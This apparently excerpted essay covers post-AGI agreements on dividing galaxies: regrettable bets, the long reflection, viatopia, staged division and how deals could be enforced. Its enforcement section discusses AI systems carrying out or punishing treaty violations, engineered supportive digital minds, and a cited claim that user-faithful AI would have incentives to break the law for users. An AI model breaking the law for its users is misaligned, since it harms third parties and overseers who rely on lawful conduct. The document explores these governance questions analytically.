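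### Promises that people may regret

Every bet and insurance contract leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it, but that alone doesn't make it a mistake. Forethought is more worried that people will later realise they reasoned badly. Someone might sell her claim to a galaxy because she couldn't imagine wanting one, then think of many ways she could have used it. Children can't sign long-term employment contracts for similar reasons. Mistakes about galaxies could also be permanent, because people may no longer be able to earn back their wealth by working. And the rich and well-connected might understand what the claims are worth before anyone else.

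Forethought suggests several guardrails:

- People might have to pass a test to show that they understand a deal before they enter it.
- Judges, perhaps with help from AI, could later cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew when they made them.
- A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim.
- Restrictions on how the winners use their resources could prevent harm to others.

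A cap would limit the damage from foolish deals, but it would also prevent much of the gain. With a 10% cap, the most Ava could achieve by staking resources on totalism would fall from 9.2 times her original impact to about 1.8 times. If the same cap applied to camps, it would rule out the agreement between humanists and utilitarians, because the humanists have to promise away 99.99% of everything if they win. So caps seem better suited to deals between individuals than to agreements about who will hold power.

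Forethought compares early deals to choices behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it. Deals made before the contest should depend less on bargaining power than deals made after it. But most people already know roughly what position they will be in. The United States and China can insure each other because each might win, whereas a small country with no chance of winning has nothing to offer in return for a share. Animals and digital minds that don't exist yet have nothing to offer either.

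### Postponing the division

*Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares early agreements about space to the Treaty of Tordesillas. Spain and Portugal divided the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus believed until his death that he had reached Asia. The post concludes that it is much too soon to divide the solar system, and recommends starting with a short list of futures to rule out, such as rule by immortal sadistic dictators, and leaving the rest open.

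The best-known proposal for waiting is the *long reflection*, promoted by Ord and MacAskill. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards do anything irreversible on a large scale. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay by Felix Stocker, quotes a description in which this could take "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Other estimates range from centuries to a million years. By Ord's figures on cosmic expansion, waiting ten thousand years would mean losing about 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a million years about 0.02%. The second figure is twice the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

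MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he sets out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A *viatopia* is a society that is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life. A society can likewise seek things that would help it towards almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It should also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

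Keeping power divided serves the same purpose. If an autocrat controlled everything, he could impose his own values and nobody could leave. With even two independent systems, people could compare them and trade between them. A society that is unsure what is valuable therefore has reason both to keep anyone from taking control and to delay allocating the galaxies.

But a society can't postpone a decision without holding some other things fixed. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson points out that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something close to a world government, with far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the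 reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever by vetoing every proposal to stop.

This is a strong objection to freezing society as a whole, but Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. A ban on launching probes to other galaxies would be much less intrusive, since people could go on changing their lives on Earth. But it would not be neutral between the camps. A camp that wants the galaxies to benefit people alive today could lose everything it cares about if those people died before the ban ended. And if digital minds copied themselves during the ban, a later vote could have a very different result from an early one.

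A pause in settlement also doesn't stop one country from pulling ahead on Earth, which would let it decide the division alone when the pause ends. People who want to postpone the division therefore need an early agreement too, at least about who will hold power while they wait. Postponing the division is compatible with agreeing early if the agreement keeps power divided and leaves open what the galaxies will be used for.

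Another compromise is to divide resources in stages. The first agreement might cover only what people could use in the next 20 years, and commit them to negotiate again near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent was. However, Forethought warns that the sides might race to become stronger before negotiations reopen, which could destroy the original agreement.

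Waiting may not make people wiser either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. The post recommends a long effort to correct these flaws before people build extremely powerful technologies, but says this might fail.

### Keeping the promise

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is very good for both humans and digital minds than to stop the stronger party from later overriding the weaker one's interests. Both sides may welcome a compromise in advance, but whichever side becomes stronger can end up with nothing to gain and something to lose by keeping to it.

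How hard it is to hold the winner to the agreement depends on what it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a winner that breaks the agreement gets everything if it goes unpunished and loses everything if someone manages to punish it. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to deter the winner from breaking the agreement.

| Winner and agreement | Score if it keeps its promise | Chance of punishment needed |
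|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians, who promised 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| Humanists, who promised 99.99% | 0.91 | 9% |
| Either of two linear camps, which promised half | 0.5 | 50% |

The human share is therefore easy to protect in this model, because utilitarians would gain so little by taking it. But even a 0.01% chance of punishment requires somebody who can still punish the winner. The gain from cheating is a tiny fraction of the total, yet it comes to 2 million galaxies, and a winner who faced no risk would have a reason to take them. The even split between linear camps is the hardest to enforce, and it gained them nothing over the contest unless fighting used up resources.

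The supermajority of supportive digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating would also design its successors to uphold the arrangement. Whether or not it is fair to engineer their consent, this protects humans only if those minds hold power as well as outnumber everyone else. Their support must also survive many generations of redesign. If each generation of supporters passed this support on to 99.9% of its successors and nobody corrected the failures, only about 37% would support the arrangement after a thousand generations. A supportive majority could do much better by checking its successors carefully, but it would have to keep checking indefinitely.

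Agreements between great powers face the same problem sooner. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a newsletter summary of its paper, objects that history is full of powerful parties who broke their earlier promises. Reputation and sanctions won't deter a country that is about to control everything. Forethought considers several other ways to hold it to a deal:

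- Balanced growth. The two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright. Each must be able to see what the other is doing. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections for this.
- Self-commitment. Each side could give control to AI systems that will carry out the agreement, or punish violations, even if its leaders later change their minds.
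- A joint enforcer. The two sides could build an AI-controlled military force that is strong enough to deter both and follows only the terms of the deal.
- Mutual dependence. They could merge functions that both need, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, so that breaking away becomes very costly.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. The main difficulty is verification. It could be hard for one side to tell whether the other is secretly developing a decisive technology, and just as hard to check that an AI system will enforce the agreement. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that AI systems that faithfully do what their users want would by default have incentives to break the law for them. Those incentives would make early promises about conduct after AGI harder to believe.

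In the replies to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader proposes that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence that aims at the good, which would also solve the problem of enforcement. Another replies that if the two countries can cooperate that closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. With a joint system, neither country would need to trust the other, but both would have to trust the system and agree in advance on how it should interpret "the good" when their values conflict.

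A very reliable enforcer would also make bad agreements last. If nobody can override it, the parties are stuck with terms they may have chosen hastily, and Forethought's proposal to cancel unwise deals can't work. If judges can tell the enforcer to cancel a deal, the stronger party can try to control the judges instead of defeating the enforcer. The parties could allow changes only when all of them consent, which would protect a humanist minority with a 0.01% share. But that rule would also let any camp that benefited from the original division block every later correction.
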